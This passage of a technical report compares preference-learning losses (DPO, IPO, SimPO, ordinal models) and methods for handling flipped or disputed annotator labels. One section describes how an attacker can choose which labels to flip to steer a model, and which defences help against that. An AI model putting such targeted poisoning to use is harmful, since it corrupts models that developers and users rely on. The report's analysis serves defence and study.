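In DPO, the two treatments agree at the start of training because the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model, which makes every gap zero. At a gap of zero, the logistic loss has a slope of −0.5 and the hinge loss has a slope of −1. Each loss therefore weights every pair equally, and the first step of gradient descent goes in the same direction for both.

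Tang and colleagues extend this comparison to other losses in *Generalized Preference Optimization*. Near zero, a smooth loss f is approximately

f(z) ≈ f(0) + f′(0)·z + ½f″(0)·z².

The middle term widens the gap in favour of the preferred response, and the last one holds the model near the reference model. For the logistic loss this gives 0.69 − 0.5z + 0.125z², which is accurate to three decimal places at a gap of 0.5. All smooth losses in the family therefore behave like a squared loss while the gaps are small, with different strengths of regularisation. (The approximation doesn't cover the hinge loss, which has no curvature at zero.)

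The losses differ once the gap z passes the margin. The hinge loss no longer changes the gap, but the squared loss (z − 1)² shrinks it back towards 1. Under the squared loss, a pair with a gap of 3 has a loss of 4, the same as a pair that the model ranks wrongly by 1.

This squared loss is IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues introduced in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They were concerned about preferences that are certain. *SLIME* (2026) explains that DPO in effect maximises the log-odds of winning, which are infinite when a response always wins, so no finite penalty can offset them. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that DPO also loses a source of regularisation because it has no separate reward model.

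IPO maximises the probability of winning instead, which can't exceed 1. If a share p of people prefer A, and the data contain only A and B in equal numbers, the ideal model multiplies the reference model's odds of writing A instead of B by exp((p − ½)/τ), where τ is the weight of the penalty. With τ at 0.1, a 70% preference multiplies the odds by about 7 and a unanimous one by about 150. With β at 0.1, DPO would multiply them by about 4,800 for the 70% preference and without limit for the unanimous one.

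IPO preserves the split when each pair has several votes, but with one vote per pair and a flexible model, it multiplies the odds by 150 whether the real share is 70% or 99%. It keeps the gap from growing forever but can't recover the real share from a single label. In practice, IPO treats that label much like a constraint, with a fixed target in place of a minimum.

That target is measured relative to the reference model, so reaching it doesn't guarantee that the trained model ranks the preferred response higher. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) shows that the margin has to be large enough to overcome the reference model's bias. If the reference model is 1,000 times as likely to write the rejected response, multiplying the odds in favor of the preferred response by 150 still leaves the rejected one nearly seven times as likely.

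Tang and colleagues compared the losses on a summarisation task, using an 11-billion-parameter preference model as the judge. They trained with each loss at many values of β and measured how often the summaries beat those of a fixed opponent. Performance rose and then fell as the models moved away from their starting point, and the curves for the different losses were similar. The squared loss did best with β near 1, and most of the others with β near 10. In a second test with another model as judge, the losses again performed about equally well, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

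This experiment is the best direct evidence that developers can often swap one loss for another, but it measured only how often summaries won. A model's summaries can win just as often when it treats a 70% preference as unanimous, and the experiment didn't test for that. Tang and colleagues also remark that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice because real preferences are almost never certain. That is true, but when a dataset has only one label per pair, a model that can memorise the labels can fit every preference as if it were certain.

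### Margins inside the logistic loss

*SimPO* (2024) keeps the logistic loss but uses the same margin for every pair. It scores a response by β times the average log-probability per token, so it needs no reference model. Averaging removes the advantage that short responses would have if the log-probabilities were summed. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) writes this as the Bradley-Terry formula with the margin γ subtracted from the gap between the two scores. If β is 2 and γ is 1, the preferred response's tokens must be about 1.65 times as likely, on average, as the rejected response's tokens for the formula to give a 50% chance that the preferred response wins.

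A margin of this kind doesn't create a stopping point. When the gap is large, the shifted loss is about exp(γ)·exp(−z), which is the ordinary loss times a constant. A margin of 1 multiplies the gradient from each well-ranked pair by about 2.7, as if the pair appeared 2.7 times in the data. The loss still has an exponential tail, so the theorem still applies to the weighted sum and the limit is unchanged.

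Other methods adjust the loss according to how strongly the annotator preferred one response over the other. For *Llama 2*, Meta added a margin to the loss based on four ratings, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". Meta found that the margin made its helpfulness model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, compared this margin with a scaled loss, which multiplies the ordinary logistic loss by the strength of the preference: 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". When the gap is near zero, the gradient from a "much better" pair is three times as large as that from a "slightly better" pair under the scaled loss, but only 1.3 times as large when the same numbers are used as margins. The team trained 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 reward models on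 6,766 pairs, either from scratch or from a model already trained to predict helpfulness ratings. They also used each loss for DPO and tested the resulting chatbots on Arena Hard, an automatic comparison of chatbot answers.

| Loss | RewardBench, from scratch | RewardBench, after ratings | Arena Hard, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic | 91.5 | 92.7 | 52.8 |
| With margin | 91.5 | 93.0 | 52.6 |
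| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 | 52.9 |

The margin made almost no difference. Scaling added about one point on RewardBench, which has 2,985 test pairs, so chance could account for much of the gain. The Arena Hard scores show no difference, and their margins of error are nearly three points. Wang and colleagues conclude that a model should account for the strength of preference, but their figures offer at best weak support for any particular method.

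Fang, Lin and colleagues set the margin without asking for ratings. In *ChARM* (2025), a reward model for role-playing chatbots, the margin depends on how much more probability the model itself assigns to the preferred response than to the rejected one. They report a 13% improvement in ranking over ordinary Bradley-Terry training. But this margin reflects the model's confidence and adds no information about what people think.

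### Learning what "slightly better" means

*Beyond Binary Preferences* replaces hand-chosen margins and multipliers with values learned from the data. It uses ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. The model still produces a single score gap, but learned thresholds divide the possible gaps into zones such as "about equal", "slightly better" and "much better". Random noise can move a judgement into a neighbouring zone.

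For example, suppose the thresholds in favour of A are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, with matching ones for B. If the gap is 2, the model predicts that 27% of labels will be "A is much better", 35% "better", 20% "slightly better" and 11% "about equal", with 8% favouring B. A label of "slightly better" is then evidence that the gap isn't very large, whereas under the ordinary logistic loss the same label pushes the gap wider, however large it already is.

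The paper compares this method with the margin and scaled losses on two datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It also tests "soft labels", its term for probabilities assigned to the four strengths of preference, such as 95%, 85%, 75% and 65%. Earlier in this report, the term meant vote shares. The table gives average RewardBench accuracy for the version whose thresholds are the same in both directions.

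| Model and dataset | Margin | Scaled | Strength as probability | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer2 | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer2 | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
| Mistral, HelpSteer3 | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer2 | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| Zephyr, HelpSteer3 | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

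Learned thresholds have the highest average, 78.5%, compared with 76.8% for the scaled loss and 75.4% for the margin. But they came first in only three of the six comparisons, and changing the base model often mattered as much as changing the loss. Learned thresholds have a clearer advantage in predicting preference strength. On 448 test pairs, they came within one level of the recorded strength 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for the other models when the researchers fitted thresholds to them after training.

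The paper also reports that when the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, the average score gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for an ordinary Bradley-Terry model, whose worst errors had gaps of about 20. A gap of 20 means the model predicts that fewer than one person in 400 million would disagree. The paper trained its models for eight epochs, so these large gaps look like the drift described above. But part of the improvement may only reflect a change of scale, since dividing every score by seven would shrink the gaps just as much without correcting any rankings. Ordinal regression can also drift unless there is a penalty on the thresholds. The paper proves that if the model can put every training pair in the correct zone, scaling up the scores and thresholds together always lowers the loss.

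### Strength is different from agreement

A rating of "much better" describes how strongly one annotator feels, while a preference share describes how many annotators agree. Suppose everyone finds A slightly better than B, while 70% of people find C much better than D and the other 30% find D much better than C. A margin based on one annotator's rating requires a wider gap between C and D than between A and B, in whichever direction that annotator prefers. The logistic loss, given everyone's votes, produces a wider gap between A and B because everyone prefers A.

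Strength ratings and agreement among annotators often rise together, as the theory of random choice predicts. *Llama 2* reports that annotators agreed more on pairs whose responses clearly differed, and its helpfulness model predicted 81% of "significantly better" labels but only 55% of "negligibly better / unsure" ones. When annotators disagree because they waver, one person's rating can therefore partly stand in for votes the developer didn't collect. But when they disagree because their values are opposed, as with the physical discipline of pets, strong ratings on both sides are a sign of conflict, and it is wrong to turn "much better" into a 95% preference share.

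The experiments on strength can't show how well these methods handle such conflict, because the data contain almost none. Wang and colleagues filtered the HelpSteer2 ratings by the same procedure as HelpSteer3's, which allows a spread of at most two points. The scale runs from −3 to 3 with no zero. The procedure removes a pair rated −1, 1 and 1 because the average rounds to zero, and it removes any pair with a wider split across zero because the spread exceeds the limit. In every pair that remained, the three remaining annotators preferred the same response.

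*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives a way to represent both measures. Its reward model gives each response a probability for every rating on a scale, so a response that some people love and others hate can have two peaks. Training maximises the probability that the preferred response gets the higher rating. The paper shows that this pushes the preferred response towards the top of the scale and the rejected one towards the bottom. If a pair has only one label, a flexible enough model would learn a single peak at the top for the preferred response and a single peak at the bottom for the rejected one, however divided people were.

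## Which treatment copes better with wrong labels

A label flip is a recorded preference that is the reverse of what the annotator meant or would hold on reflection. The hinge loss can handle flips better, but only when each pair has several votes and the model can score each pair independently. A few reversed votes then change the size of a majority but rarely change which side wins. Otherwise, random flips can cause models trained with either loss to rank responses wrongly. Developers can correct for flips, but each correction assumes something about which labels are wrong and may remove sincere disagreement along with the mistakes.

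### Mistakes by pair and by annotator

The simplest assumption, called uniform flips, is that every label has the same probability ε of being reversed, regardless of the pair or the annotator. Misclicks fit this assumption fairly well, since they are as likely on one pair as on another.

Other mistakes are more likely on some pairs than on others, so *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) gives each pair its own flip probability. Suppose everyone truly prefers A to B on two pairs, but 5% of labels flip on the easy pair and 40% on the hard one. The votes will split 95 to 5 and 60 to 40, and the logistic loss will produce score gaps of 2.94 and 0.41, even though the true preferences are equally unanimous. If a confidently worded wrong answer misleads most annotators, the flip rate exceeds one half, the majority label is wrong, and more votes make the mistake look more certain.

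Uneven errors are less troublesome when they depend only on which side a response appears. Suppose annotators favour the left-hand response, wrongly choosing it 30% of the time when the right-hand one is better, but making the opposite mistake only 10% of the time. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) shows that, for training on pairs, this pattern is equivalent to a uniform one, because swapping the two responses only changes the sign of the score gap. If the responses are placed at random, the flip rate in this example is 20% for every pair.

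Flip rates also differ between annotators. In 1979, A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each annotator's error rate without knowing the right answers. It starts with the majority's answers and measures how often each annotator agrees with them. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators, and repeats both steps until the results settle. Suppose one annotator is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. If the first votes for A and the others for B, the odds in favour of A are 9 × (2/3)², or 4 to 1, so the method favours A even though most annotators chose B. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, point to a version for preference pairs called Crowd-BT, which adds one reliability weight per annotator to the Bradley-Terry model. Both methods require a record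 of who cast each vote.

### What 20% flips do to one pair

If a share p of annotators prefers A and each label flips with probability ε, the share of recorded votes for A is

(1−ε)p + ε(1−p) = ½ + (1−2ε)(p−½).

Flipped labels pull every preference share towards one half. If 20% of labels are flipped, a true share of 0.7 appears in the data as 0.62 (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2).

| True share for A | Recorded share | Logistic gap without flips | Logistic gap with flips | Hinge gap with flips |
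|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62% | 0.85 | 0.49 | 1 |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 1 |
| 100% | 80% | no finite gap | 1.39 | 1 |

Both losses still put A ahead of B when some labels are flipped. For the 70% pair, with β set to 1, reinforcement learning under the logistic loss multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by 2.3 without flips and by 1.6 with them. Under the hinge loss, it multiplies the odds by 2.7 in both cases.

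The hinge gap is stable only because it does not depend on the size of the majority. Wrong labels make the logistic gap too small, but a developer who knows the flip rate can correct it. For example, if the flip rate is 0.2, a gap of 0.49 corresponds to a recorded majority share of 0.62, and the true share is (0.62 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.7.

The table also assumes that the pair has many votes and that the model can set that pair's score gap without affecting any other pair. With a single vote per pair, a flexible model can fit a flipped label as easily as a correct one, under either loss. A less flexible model uses the same weights for many pairs, so wrong votes on one pair change the scores on others and can reverse the order of pairs where most votes are right.

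### How random flips reverse a ranking

In 2010 Philip Long and Rocco Servedio proved that wrong labels can make training fail with a wide class of convex losses, meaning losses whose curves never bend downwards. For any flip rate above zero and below one half, they constructed a dataset that a simple weighted sum classifies perfectly when the labels are clean. After labels are randomly flipped at that rate, minimising the convex loss on that dataset does no better than guessing.

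Their construction translates easily into preference pairs. Suppose people always prefer the more accurate of two responses, and the model scores each response by a weighted sum of its accuracy and brevity. Each of the four pairs has the same number of votes.

| Pair | Preferred response's advantage in accuracy | Its advantage in brevity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 and 4 | 1 | −1 |

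A model that scores accuracy alone ranks all four pairs correctly. If 20% of the votes on each pair flip, the logistic loss is lowest with a weight of 0.082 on accuracy and 0.130 on brevity. Pairs 3 and 4 then each have a gap of −0.048, so the model prefers the less accurate response in half of the pairs, even though 80% of the votes on every pair are correct.

Pair 1 causes the problem. Its gap is 20 times the weight on accuracy, and a large gap greatly increases the loss when some of the pair's votes are wrong. Training therefore keeps the weight on accuracy low. That leaves pair 2 with too small a gap, so training raises the weight on brevity, which puts pairs 3 and 4 in the wrong order. Without flipped votes, the weight on accuracy could keep growing until it ordered all four pairs correctly.

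Long and Servedio's theorem assumes a smooth loss, so it doesn't cover the hinge loss. But the hinge loss also fails on the same four pairs, and by a larger amount. The weights that minimize it are 0.05 for accuracy and 0.19 for brevity, which give pairs 3 and 4 a gap of −0.14.

A model that could score each pair separately would rank all four correctly under either loss, given enough votes. A large language model is far more flexible than a weighted sum of two features, but it also has to generalise between pairs.

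### Losses that random flips don't affect

Some losses avoid this problem for every model, however restricted. Aritra Ghosh and colleagues, and separately Brendan van Rooyen and colleagues in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise* (2015), studied losses for which the penalty at z and the penalty at −z add up to a constant:

ℓ(z) + ℓ(−z) = C.

If each label flips with probability ε, the average loss on a label that should favour A is then

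(1−ε)·ℓ(z) + ε·ℓ(−z) = (1−2ε)·ℓ(z) + εC.

Flipping labels multiplies the average loss by a positive number and adds a constant. Neither changes which scores minimize the loss, so training on flipped labels gives the same solution as training on clean labels, provided there are enough labels for the averages to hold.

The hinge loss meets this condition only for gaps between −1 and 1. In that range the two penalties add up to 2, which is why opposing votes cancelled out earlier. At a gap of 3 the penalties are 0 and 4, so they add up to 4. The logistic loss doesn't meet the condition over any range. Its two penalties add up to 1.39 at a gap of zero, 1.63 at a gap of 1 and 3.10 at a gap of 3.

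Van Rooyen and colleagues proposed removing the hinge loss's corner, which leaves the straight line 1 − z. This "unhinged" loss falls without limit as z grows, so it needs a penalty on large weights. On the four pairs above, its best weights are proportional to the total advantages in accuracy and brevity, 23 and 3, so it ranks every pair correctly with or without flips. A hinge loss gives the same weights if its penalty is strong enough to keep every gap within the margin.

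The table shows the share of examples that each loss misclassified in one of their experiments.

| Flipped labels | Hinge | Logistic | Unhinged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 20% | 19% | 9% | 0% |
| 30% | 31% | 17% | 1% |
| 40% | 39% | 31% | 2% |

On a second task with 20% of labels flipped, the hinge loss misclassified 12%, the logistic loss 3% and the unhinged loss almost none. The hinge results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points on both tasks at this rate, but they do not support the idea that the hinge loss is naturally robust.

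These were ordinary classification tasks, not preference data. The 2026 preference experiments described below compare versions of the logistic loss and do not include the hinge loss. The earlier batch-cutting experiment tested a constraint method against Bradley-Terry training, but the constraint method counts violations instead of penalising their size. None of these experiments compares the logistic loss with the hinge loss on the same preference pairs with the same flipped labels.

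### The price of ignoring flips

A loss that meets the condition guarantees only that flipped labels don't change the answer, which may be bad to begin with. If the brevity advantage in pair 2 were 30 instead of 5, the unhinged loss would give brevity a larger weight than accuracy, 28 to 23, and would rank pairs 3 and 4 wrongly even with perfect labels. The loss has the same slope for every pair, however well the model already ranks it, so one extreme pair can outweigh the others.

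A bounded loss limits the damage a single label can do, but it can't be convex. (If a curve bends upwards at z, the condition forces it to bend downwards at −z, so the only convex curves that qualify are straight lines.) The usual example is the sigmoid loss, 1/(1+exp(z)), which never exceeds 1. Its slope at a gap of −5 is only 0.007, compared with 0.99 for the logistic loss. A label that strongly contradicts the model therefore has almost no influence, which helps if the label is wrong but means that training may never correct the model if the label is right.

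All losses of this type also discard the preference share. If a share p of people prefers A, the average loss is

p·ℓ(z) + (1−p)·ℓ(−z) = (2p−1)·ℓ(z) + (1−p)C,

and its lowest point is at the same gap whether p is 51% or 99%. With the sigmoid loss, that gap is infinite. Minimising the sigmoid loss is the same as maximising the average probability of the votes, which is the objective Lambert warns against.

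No loss function can separate wrong labels from real disagreement when the number of wrong labels is unknown. If 80% of people prefer A and every label is right, the data look the same as if everyone preferred A and 20% of the labels had been flipped. A loss designed to ignore flipped labels therefore has to treat both cases as unanimous, while one that recovers preference shares has to treat both as an 80% preference for A.

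*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) describes a compromise called ROPO, which adds a multiple of the sigmoid loss to the ordinary DPO loss. This gives a label that the model contradicts relatively less influence than DPO does, but the combined loss is still unbounded and does not fully protect against flipped labels.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

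Developers who can estimate the flip rate can build it into the logistic loss. The two best-known ways of doing this have opposite effects.

Conservative DPO uses label smoothing, which replaces each recorded vote for A with a soft label of 1−ε:

(1−ε)·log(1+exp(−z)) + ε·log(1+exp(z)).

With ε at 0.2, a single vote for A then gives a gap of 1.39 instead of one that keeps growing.

Robust DPO applies a correction that Nagarajan Natarajan and colleagues published in 2013. They looked for a loss that equals the clean loss on average after the flips. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, give the result for DPO:

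[(1−ε)·log(1+exp(−z)) − ε·log(1+exp(z))]/(1−2ε).

A label that should favour A stays correct with probability 1−ε and flips with probability ε, and a flip replaces z with −z. Averaging the loss over both cases cancels the two terms containing log(1+exp(z)) and leaves the ordinary logistic loss.

Because log(1+exp(z)) equals log(1+exp(−z)) + z, conservative DPO is the ordinary logistic loss plus εz, and robust DPO is the same loss minus εz/(1−2ε). The label smoothing in conservative DPO therefore pulls every gap z back towards zero, while the unbiased correction in robust DPO pushes it further out.

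For the pair with a true share of 70% and a recorded share of 62%, robust DPO recovers the correct gap of 0.85. Conservative DPO gives 0.29, further from the truth than the uncorrected 0.49, because smoothing acts like a second round of flips. Smoothing doesn't undo label errors, but it limits how closely a flexible model can fit any one label.

With 20% flips, robust DPO's loss on a single vote for A keeps falling by at least 0.33 for every extra point of gap, so a model that can memorise individual labels will memorise the flipped ones more strongly than under ordinary DPO. The correction also makes the estimates noisier as the flip rate rises, because the weights on the formula's two terms go from 1.33 and −0.33 at 20% flips to 3 and −2 at 40%.

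A third option is to assume, as Christiano and colleagues did, that some answers are random. When set for 20% flipped labels, this method also recovers the gap of 0.85, and it caps the loss from any one label at 1.61. However, it makes the loss function non-convex.

### Looking for the wrong labels

A single flip rate applies equally to obviously wrong and obviously right labels. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu instead give each comparison its own reliability weight w, the assumed probability that its label is correct. At w = 1 the pair counts as it would in ordinary DPO, at ½ it has no effect, and at 0 the model trains on the reversed label.

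RW-DPO starts with an ordinary DPO model. It then lowers the weights of the labels that the model contradicts, retrains with the new weights, and repeats both steps. A penalty on low weights keeps most weights at exactly 1. With the settings used for the language model, a label that the model contradicts by one standard deviation of the score gaps gets a weight of 0.91 on the first pass. At two standard deviations the weight is 0.66, and at four it is 0.58.

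To test this, Luo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,852 comparisons from UltraFeedback, with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. They used a reward model to compare each trained model's answers to 2,000 prompts with those of a baseline trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. The table gives win rates against this baseline, averaged over three runs, and 50% means the two models did equally well. Conservative and robust DPO used the true flip rate.

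| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Conservative DPO | – | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Conservative DPO did worse than no correction and robust DPO did better, as expected from the algebra. Neither RW-DPO nor PLC-DPO performed worse as the flip rate rose. PLC-DPO, the earlier of the two, mixes each label with its reverse in proportions that depend on the score gap.

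These two methods may not have succeeded by finding the flipped labels. RW-DPO lowered the weights of about 30% of the flipped labels and 11% to 13% of the others, and at most half of the labels it flagged had been flipped. PLC-DPO did just as well, although its corrections fell on flipped labels no more often than chance. Both also beat ordinary DPO on data without added flips. They may have corrected errors already in UltraFeedback, or they may have kept the model from fitting every label too closely over two passes through the data. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

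Finding flipped labels is hard for any method when each pair has only one label. Luo and colleagues prove that even if a developer knew the true score gap z for a pair, and its label was as likely to be flipped as not, the best possible guess about whether it had flipped would be wrong with probability 1/(1+exp(|z|)). This is 30% at a gap of 0.85 and 5% at a gap of 3. Identifying every flip in a dataset of 20,000 labels would require gaps of about 10, at which only one person in 22,000 would disagree with the majority. In simulations where flips occurred only on pairs with gaps of at least 3.5, RW-DPO found 95% of them, and 91% of its flags were correct, but gaps that large are uncommon in real preferences.

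*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding labels that don't fit those of similar responses. It matches labelled responses with the model's predictions. A match gets a high penalty if the two responses differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. The method matches only a set fraction of the data, equal to one minus the estimated share of wrong labels, and leaves the cases with the highest penalties out of training.

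They tested this on ratings of single responses, reduced to "high" or "low", rather than on preference pairs. They flipped 20% of the training labels and measured how much of the variation in clean test labels each model explained.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8.7% | 39.5% | 64.2% |
| Best competing method | 27.5% | 45.6% | 75.2% |
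| Optimal transport | 30.8% | 46.1% | 77.2% |

Other ways of handling noisy labels achieved most of the same improvement over ordinary training. In a separate test, reinforcement learning with the new reward model raised a Qwen model's safety score on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, from 0.727 to 0.745. The method outperforms training that treats every label as correct, but these results don't show whether constraints or probabilities are the better starting point, because the method replaces neither.

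### Estimating how many labels are wrong

Pan and colleagues also estimated the share of wrong labels in five public datasets. They used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Flagged as possibly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | people and AI | 1.4% |
| HelpSteer | people | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | AI | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | people | 39.0% |
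| SHP | people | 47.8% |

The last two figures are hard to believe as error rates. If 47.8% of the labels in SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes, had flipped at random, even a unanimous preference would appear as a split of 52 to 48. A flag means only that a model would have predicted a different label, and that may be because the model is wrong or because the annotators disagree.

The format of the data could also explain much of the gap between datasets. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses won, but Pan and colleagues' method needs a label for each response on its own, and they don't explain how they converted the data. If they marked winners as good and losers as bad, the method would flag many correct labels. A mediocre response can win against a worse one and lose against a better one, and a reward model that sees only that response can't predict both results.

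The corrections depend on these estimates. A developer who accepted the HH-RLHF figure would leave out 39% of the dataset under the optimal-transport method. Under robust DPO, the same figure would set the weights of the formula's two terms to 2.8 and −1.8.

### Flips chosen by an attacker

All the corrections so far assume that flips are accidents. Yang, Xu and Lai study an attacker who tries to steer the model towards a particular behaviour by choosing which labels to flip. They use a simplified language model whose score gap is a weighted sum of features, as in the accuracy and brevity examples. In this model, flipping a pair changes the training gradient by β times the difference between the two responses' features, whatever the current weights are. The attacker can therefore calculate every flip's effect in advance and choose flips whose effects add up in the desired direction.

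A defender can make the same calculation. Flipping a label reverses the direction of the pair's feature difference but leaves its size unchanged, so the defender can use the size to judge how much damage a flip could do, even without knowing whether the label has been flipped. Yang and colleagues propose removing the pairs with the largest differences, up to the number of flips the defender expects.

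They trained on 160,000 SHP pairs with 30% of the labels flipped, which they call a severe stress test rather than an estimate of real attacks. The table shows how much each model differs from one trained by ordinary DPO on the original labels. Lower is better, and zero means the two models behave identically on the test responses.

| Method | Random flips | Flips on the largest differences | Flips aimed at a target |
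|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Robust DPO | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| Dr. DPO | 0.082 | 0.423 | 1.066 |
| Removing large differences | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| DPO with a weight penalty | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Removal and a weight penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |

Robust DPO was the best method against random flips and the worst against targeted ones. Both results follow from the algebra above. With a flip rate of 30%, the correction adds a constant push of 0.75 in the direction each label points. The wrong pushes tend to cancel out when flips are random, but they add up when an attacker has coordinated them.

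Dr. DPO reduces the influence of labels to which the model assigns low probability. At the setting used here, its objective amounts to the average probability of the labels, so optimising it is equivalent to minimising the sigmoid loss, one of the losses that random flips shouldn't affect. It nevertheless did worse than ordinary DPO under random flips. The guarantee applies to the best solution with unlimited data, which ordinary training may not reach. Under attack, Dr. DPO can do harm, because once the model has learned the attacker's labels, it assigns low probability to the honest ones and the method reduces their influence.

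Removing pairs worked almost perfectly against the attack it was designed for but not against the targeted one, because only 42% of the attacker's flips were on the pairs it removed. A penalty that kept the weights near the reference model helped more. But even with no flips, the penalty alone moved the model 0.069 away from ordinary DPO. In smaller tests on three datasets, the versions with a penalty did worse than ordinary DPO when the attacker had flipped only 5% of the labels.

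### When the dissenting vote is sincere

A method that gives less weight to improbable labels also gives less weight to minority opinions. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, and 10% of labels flip at random. Then 27 of every 34 recorded votes for B are sincere and 7 are flips, so lowering the weight of all votes for B would discount far more opinions than mistakes. If 90% prefer A, half the votes for B are flips, and only with a larger majority do flips outnumber sincere votes. At 99%, about 92% of the votes for B are flips.

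Robust DPO can erase a minority preference without examining individual labels. Suppose a developer assumes that 20% of labels are flipped when all of them are correct. The correction then raises a 70% share to 83% and nearly doubles the gap, from 0.85 to 1.61. If the minority is 20% or less, the correction treats all its votes as errors, and the estimated gap is no longer finite. In one of Luo and colleagues' simulations with no flips, robust DPO's estimates had a relative error of 0.445, compared with 0.162 for ordinary DPO.

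Dawid and Skene's method can go further and reverse the minority's votes. It assumes that every question has one right answer. If seven annotators consistently prefer short responses and three consistently prefer long ones, the method treats the majority's preference as correct and estimates that the other three are always wrong. Because their errors are consistent, it counts each of their votes for a long response as evidence for the short one, which turns a 7 to 3 split into 10 to 0. Crowd-BT can also reverse the votes of any annotator whose reliability weight falls below one half.

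The optimal-transport method has a similar weakness. Pan and colleagues assume that correct labels agree with those of similar responses, and they acknowledge that systematic errors could violate this assumption. Consistent minority preferences could violate it too. If most people want brief medical answers and a few want every detail, the labels from those few will be the hardest to match.

These methods are safest when there is independent evidence that the dissenting labels are mistakes, such as a failed attention check or an annotator who reverses the label when asked again. This matters because most disagreement between annotators seems to have other causes. Tests with artificial flips can't show how much sincere disagreement a method removes, because they treat every original label as correct. The data in these tests also usually contain no minority opinions to protect. UltraFeedback's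 labels, for instance, came from an AI model, so no person's opinion was lost when RW-DPO overruled them.

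## Why annotators disagree and whether reward models record it

A developer who corrects for wrong labels has to decide how many dissenting votes are mistakes. Some researchers argue that most disagreement carries information, while others doubt that every sincere vote reflects a preference. In MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets with several votes per pair, annotators seem to disagree mostly about style and what the prompt asks for. Reward models trained on these datasets are about as confident on pairs where annotators disagree as on pairs where they agree, even when training uses every vote.

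### Disagreement as information

In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued against the assumption that every item in a dataset has one true label. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites them for the view that disagreement can reflect ambiguity or differences in interpretation, and gives its own example, the date of Malaysia's independence. Malaya became independent in 1957 and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so a split between the two dates reflects an ambiguity in the question.

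*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) reports that Barbara Plank called annotator disagreement "human label variation" in 2022 and argued that it is often a signal. This is a practical reason to keep each annotator's labels. Aida Davani and colleagues built models that do so, and the 2026 paper reports that such models can beat majority-vote training on subjective tasks.

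Khurana, Nalisnick and colleagues (2024), in *Crowd-Calibrator*, trained a small network for each annotator who had labelled more than 2,000 posts for hate speech. They combined the networks' predictions to estimate how a crowd would split, and their system abstained from classifying a post when the main model's prediction was far from that estimate. On this task, it did about as well as existing methods for deciding when to abstain. It did better than those methods at judging whether one sentence follows from another, but for that task the team had 100 labels per item to learn from.

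Forcing people to choose can also make them look more divided than they are. Chua and colleagues asked 20 Malaysians to mark AI responses as acceptable or not, with three responses per prompt and three people judging each. For 79% of the 107 prompts, at least two responses were each accepted by two or more judges. However, participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting at random at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts. The study shows that people readily accept more than one answer. The stronger claim that the extra answers reflect shared local views depends on participants' written reasons.

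### Answers without a preference behind them

Keeping every vote is useful only if the votes express opinions that annotators actually hold. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check this before considering how to combine votes. They draw on survey research, starting with Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people gave nearly unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart. These people seem to answer without having an opinion, which researchers call a non-attitude. Others form an opinion on the spot, so the wording of a question can affect their answer. For example, a 90% survival rate appeals to them more than a 10% death rate.

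Ghafouri and colleagues looked for this in AI data by searching two datasets for very similar items that the same person had rated on a 100-point scale. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of 683 cases in PRISM, and in 36% of 673 cases in PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls 100 and a reworded version 0.

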